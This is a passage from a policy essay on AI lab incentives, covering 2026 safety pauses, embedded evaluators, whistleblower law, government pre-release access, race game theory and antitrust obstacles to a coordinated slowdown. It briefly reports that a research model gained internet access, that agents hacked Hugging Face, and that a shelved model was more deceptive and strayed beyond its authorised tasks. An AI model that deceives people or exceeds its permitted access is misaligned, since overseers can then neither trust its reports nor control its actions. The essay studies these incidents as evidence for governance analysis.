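The episode supports GovAI's point about honesty, because Anthropic declared the threshold once doing so no longer risked a pause. Securities law could also explain the declaration, since investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of its prospectus. The declaration did not prevent Anthropic from raising $81 billion.

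### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI made an immediate sacrifice at least three times in the late summer of 2026. The first was the August pause described earlier. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026), the company announced it as a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating the company's most capable models. This pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

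During the second pause, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

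| Decision | What prompted it | Evidence of foresight |
|---|---|---|
| August pause | The Hugging Face incident, and early signs that a coming model might reach the "Critical" threshold | Some, because the company was also preparing for a future model |
| September pause | A research model's access to the internet | Little, because the failure had already happened |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in tests before release | The most, because the company acted before releasing the model |

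A rule and an incident both contributed to the August decision. Under the existing rule for the Critical threshold, OpenAI's leaders had already agreed in principle that some dangers justified stopping. The Hugging Face incident then gave them an immediate reason to act, and nobody can tell whether early signs from the new model would have been enough on their own.

The shelved model is the best evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch before anyone gets hurt. But two recent incidents had made the danger vivid, and a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. OpenAI may also have lost little by shelving it, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. None of the three decisions shows what a leader would do about a commercially attractive model whose only known fault was a small chance of catastrophe ten years later.

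### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator can give a leader an immediate reason to care about a distant risk. If the evaluator reports that a company skipped its tests, the leader may face angry staff, worried customers and questions from regulators long before any disaster. In the release example, when a breach has a 10% chance of becoming public, the company's value would have to fall by 91% to deter the leader, but when the chance is 90%, a fall of about 10% is enough.

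In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

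In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers knew that important evidence was missing.

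Outside reviews can also arrive too late to affect a decision. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models on 15 July was low, but thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Readers learned this almost four months after that date. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a risk report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the board can approve the report before the reviewers finish.

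Evaluators at AI companies are only partly like bank examiners. Examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away, whereas evaluators rely on agreements with the companies they assess. Evaluators can report a breach of a safety commitment, but someone else has to impose a penalty. Their findings could trigger the forfeiture of a deposit or of the leader's deferred shares, which would make the leader's loss certain and immediate.

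### Employees who speak up

Employees may notice a skipped test before outsiders do. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also says no agreement will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

Other companies have used contracts to keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped these terms after the news site Vox reported them. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable scores but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

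Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a reasonable belief that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. It doesn't cover other employees or disclosures to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share reports with their directors every quarter. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

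These laws protect an employee's job but not the value of their shares. In the release example, someone with $40 million in shares would give up a $4 million gain if their warning stopped the early release. America's securities regulator pays successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. But 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is only $300,000, so a similar reward would not make up for the loss, and employees would still have to act mainly out of conscience.

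### Government access before release

A government with access to a model before its release can delay the launch, which is a more immediate threat to a lab than a lawsuit. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement.

The government soon went beyond examining models and began to intervene in their release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. According to the Future of Life Institute, the order covering one of them, Fable 5, cited national security. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI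 Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

In the release example, a government that reliably blocked untested models would remove the $1 billion gain from early release, regardless of the leader's patience or beliefs about the risk. But the leader has to know that finishing the tests will satisfy the government. In *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), The Information reported that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. If leaders don't know why the government might suspend a model, they may put their effort into lobbying instead of safety. The government's concern with national security could also lead it to overlook other dangers.

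### Can a loss of trust enforce a promise?

The simplest objection to company commitments is that the company can rewrite them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the person in charge of the safety policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. It also sets the goals in its public safety roadmap and judges whether it has met them. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reports that it met one of its safeguard-testing goals three months early.

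When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in this account, but it is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of skilled researchers. For the same reason, publicly abandoning a practice should make it harder for a company to recruit them.

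Anthropic lost some trust by reversing its pledge. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some stopped believing any AI company's safety promises. There is no clear sign of a comparable commercial loss. Anthropic might have attracted even more staff or money if it had kept the pledge, but it still went public nine months after the reversal.

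One reason may be that if four leading developers all weaken their pledges, a disappointed researcher or customer cannot easily move to one that hasn't. Employees can punish a company, but OpenAI's staff used that power in 2023 to bring back a chief executive, not to enforce a safety rule. In the release example, a loss of trust would have to cost the company $50 billion to cancel its gain.

A notice period would make promises harder to abandon. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. Suppose instead that any weakening took effect only six months after it was announced. The present-biased leader who wants to skip a test in June could not change the rule in time, and would still want the rule to apply to later tests. The leader in the release example could get around the rule by announcing the change six months ahead, but staff, customers and regulators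 would have that time to object before the company released the model.

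## Competition between labs

The release example has so far left out competitors. Real lab leaders usually expect a competitor to launch something similar soon, which can push even a leader with good incentives to release early.

### When a rival will release anyway

Suppose a rival is about to release an equally powerful and untested model. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model can then use the rival's, so the company's own release adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe instead of 1. The expected harm the leader could prevent by waiting falls from $100 billion to $10 billion.

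| Who decides, discounting at 3% (all figures hypothetical) | Gain | Loss today if the rival waits | Loss today if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who weighs society's gain and loss | $50 billion | $74 billion | $7.4 billion |
| A leader who bears 2% of all the harm, whoever causes it | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.15 billion |
| A leader with unlimited liability for the company's own model | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

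All three hold back if the rival waits and release if it doesn't. The last row assumes that the two models are equally likely to cause a disaster once both are available. Because a court would ignore what the rival's model might have done, liability keeps more of its deterrent effect than conscience does, though not quite enough to prevent release here.

The first row makes the release look better than it is, because much of the $50 billion may be business taken from the rival. The release benefits society only if it creates more than $7.4 billion of new value.

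Two leaders like the one in the second row both finish the tests if each expects the other to. If each expects the other to launch, both launch, and both are worse off than if both had finished the tests.

### A race in which the catastrophe cancels out

Tan models a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. V is the value of winning, S the share of it that goes to the player who comes second, and π the chance that the system is safe. If it isn't safe, both players lose D. The leader also pays a cost I to deploy. Their expected payoffs are

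Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys once leading pays better than following. The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison, and the prize at which the race ends is

V* = I / [π(1 − 2S)]

A worse catastrophe therefore does not delay deployment at all. The table uses I = 10, π = 0.9 and S = 0.

| Smallest prize at which (hypothetical units) | D = 1,000 | D = 2,000 |
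|---|---|---|
| A player deploys to avoid coming second | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Deployment is worth the leader's own expected loss | 122.2 | 233.3 |
| Deployment is worth both players' expected losses | 233.3 | 455.6 |

With a prize of 50 and D = 1,000, the leader expects to lose 65 and the follower 100. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would still rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", which widens as D grows.

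The players in the model are countries, but the logic carries over to anything a lab leader would lose whichever company caused the disaster, including the leader's own life. It does not carry over to damages, prison or forfeited shares, which fall only on the company at fault. If the leader alone pays a penalty P when the system proves unsafe, the threshold becomes

V* = [I + (1 − π)P] / [π(1 − 2S)]

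With P = 2D, or 2,000, the threshold is 233.3, the same as the social optimum. The penalty has to be twice D because D has cancelled out, so P must account for both players' losses. With P = 500, the threshold rises only to 66.7.

Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and sees the rule as a guide for disasters that society would survive. But the paper's proposal needs a smaller penalty than its formula suggests. The formula charges the penalty only if the system is unsafe, while under the proposal a player would forfeit money held in escrow for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. If the forfeiture were certain, a penalty of 200, a tenth of what the formula requires, would raise the threshold to 233.3.

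The model also quantifies the belief that a safer company should lead. If the leader thinks its own system is safe with probability 0.9 and the rival's with probability 0.85, coming first seems to prevent an expected loss of 50 (0.05 × 1,000). That exceeds the cost of 10, so the leader would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, and a worse catastrophe would give it more reason to hurry.

### Two assumptions behind the race

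Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, because the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. That may be true of a future system that can rapidly improve itself, but it fits an ordinary release poorly, since people pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the same time, and a company that launches second still sells its model. If the follower kept 40% of the prize, the threshold would be 55.6, five times as high as if it got nothing.

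The other assumption is that waiting does not lower the risk. In the model, safety research raises π over time, but the comparison between leading and following uses the same π for both, so if a player waits, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system.

Suppose instead that the rival might wait too. If both players finish their tests, π rises to 0.99 and each has an even chance of coming first. With a prize of 50 and D = 1,000, mutual waiting is worth 9.75 to each, compared with −65 for deploying now and −100 for waiting while the rival deploys. The leader should wait unless the rival is more than 68% likely to deploy at once. If D doubles to 2,000, that threshold rises to 82%. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the leader's decision again once there is a reasonable chance that the rival will wait.

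Tan also predicts that a warning shot, a limited disaster that reveals the danger, will not slow the race by itself. Events in the summer of 2026 are some evidence against this. OpenAI paused training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the same incident as one of two reasons for slowing the whole industry. But he also asked for coordination with competitors, which the model implies a leader would need.

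### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

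Careful development by both is stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while the other stays careful. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2, it comes to 18.

| Own choice, then the rival's (hypothetical payoffs) | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerated, careful | 78 | 58 |
| Careful, accelerated | 42 | 22 |
| Accelerated, accelerated | 60 | 40 |

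When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both were careful. When c is 30, each country does best to match its rival, so the outcome is stable if both are careful or both accelerate.

The two models therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the second, accelerating remains the best reply to an accelerating rival however large c is, because the careful country suffers c anyway. This is the same cancellation as in Tan's model. Tan assumes the race is already under way, while Abraham and colleagues ask whether it needs to begin. Both models also assume that a second dangerous developer adds no danger, which is close to the tenth of a point in the release example. If each new AI model brought its own risks, holding back would be worthwhile even after a rival had launched.

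Restraint can survive a prisoner's dilemma if careful work earns enough before AGI arrives. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries keep investing until AGI arrives, and p is the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round. In the c = 10 case, a country stays careful if this earns it at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating would when p is 0.9, and at least 8 more when p is 0.5. Customers who prefer reliable models could provide the smaller advantage, but probably not the larger one, so restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

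A company's incentive to pause also depends on its place in the race. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the catastrophe needed to make the frontrunner pause gets smaller as its chance of losing falls, because a secure leader gains little by rushing. The companies behind are the bigger worry, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In a simplified version of that experiment's game, unsafe development by both players is the only stable outcome until the risk of disaster reaches about 52%. Above about 92%, only safe development is stable, and between those levels, either outcome is stable. A disaster in this version wipes out the unsafe player's winnings but not the safe player's, so even a loss that falls only on the company taking the risk may have to be very likely before it stops a race.

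### Sharing the prize

If labs race mainly because the winner keeps so much, they could agree in advance to share the winnings. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Tan applies the idea to the race by guaranteeing the second player a share.

| Follower's share of the prize (hypothetical, with I = 10 and π = 0.9) | Prize at which a player deploys |
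|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1 |
| 25% | 22.2 |
| 40% | 55.6 |
| 47.6% | 233.3 |
| 50% | Never |

The shares have to be almost equal to reach the social optimum for D = 1,000. If they are exactly equal, no lab wants to deploy first, because the leader pays to deploy and gets no more than the follower. That would also stop a safe and useful release.

Sharing the prize with a rival has a larger effect than giving the same amount to charity or the public, because it reduces the winner's payoff and also raises the loser's. A donation only reduces the winner's payoff, so a company would have to give away about 95% of the prize to match the effect of sharing 47.6% with its rival.

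Companies already share some winnings through ownership. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, a competitor. If Google kept that fraction of a prize Anthropic won, Google's threshold for deploying first would rise from 11.1 to about 12.8. Much larger cross-holdings would weaken the race further, but would also weaken competition on price and quality.

The value of a promise to share also depends on whether it can be enforced. In Tan's model, the winner gains overwhelming power, and a country or company with that much power could refuse to share.

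### Slowing down together

The simplest way to remove the fear of a rival's launch is to require every company by law to finish its tests. The leader in the release example would then lose the $1 billion reward for launching early and could no longer use the rival's untested model as an excuse. Making competitors share a failed company's damages would also give each of them a reason to support such a law.

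In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement acknowledging the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories said the world did not yet have the tools to pace progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an AI "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

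In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The legislation he proposed in November would limit self-improving AI and cover risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

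The evaluators come first because a slowdown is worth little if nobody can detect cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) works out how much monitoring two countries need. Suppose a country values compliance at 20 more than a renewed race, and undetected cheating at 60 more than a renewed race. Monitors then have to catch at least two thirds of cheating before it succeeds. If technical progress halves the time cheating takes, the monitoring has to be twice as intensive.

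Transparency can also backfire near the end of a race. Tan expects a leading lab that sees its rival is far behind to take time over safety, but thinks a trailing lab that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement between labs. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. An analysis in Lawfare warns that a detailed agreement about when companies will bring products to market could be condemned outright, in which case a court would not consider the safety reasons for it.

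Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate or at least enable talks between the labs. The government would not have to take part, but it would have to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported the essay on the day it appeared. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has no equivalent body to ask for a waiver.

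Six days later, on 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that a coordinated slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. They want an injunction and damages of three times their loss.

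*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the replies as acceptance, and the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs have no internal documents and must still prove an agreement, because rivals can reach the same view separately. But a leader who sees a request for permission quoted in a lawsuit has a reason to say less about coordination next time.

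The companies' motives are open to doubt, because a slowdown that protects the public could also protect the leading companies from cheaper competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies sought a broad exemption from Congress and regulators, which goes further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

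Labs may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their joint safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for this work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether antitrust law already allows such cooperation or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. Another article in Lawfare suggests that regulators could promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it outright.

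Guidance of this kind would probably be enough for companies to share test methods or warn one another about dangerous behaviour. It would give less assurance to companies that want to agree on release dates. A law is safer for them than a pact, because companies do not make an agreement with one another by obeying the same law. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

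### Companies abroad

An American law cannot make a Chinese company finish testing its models. A government can bar a foreign company's model from its own market, but that does little to prevent a catastrophe that starts elsewhere or to control a model whose weights anyone can download. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He supports keeping export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety.

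The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. Suppose foreign developers are six months behind. A rule that delays American companies by one month leaves them five months ahead, but a year's delay puts them six months behind. In the release example, the leader needs only enough time to finish the tests, so foreign competition is a weak argument for skipping them. It is a stronger argument against a long national pause, which might only postpone the danger until a foreign company released a similar model. Even then, the extra months would help if companies and governments used them to prepare defences.

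A longer slowdown would need an agreement between governments. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline would let each side report incidents but wouldn't show whether either is secretly training a more powerful model.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States and China face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma, because racing to superintelligence would endanger the survival of both. If so, each would prefer restraint as long as it could trust the other. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues, both governments must believe that c is large, since a government that doubts the danger has no such reason to wait. Lab leaders can influence that belief by publishing evidence of a model's dangers, which gives both governments a reason to slow down. Hiding that evidence to protect a launch makes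 the race harder to stop.
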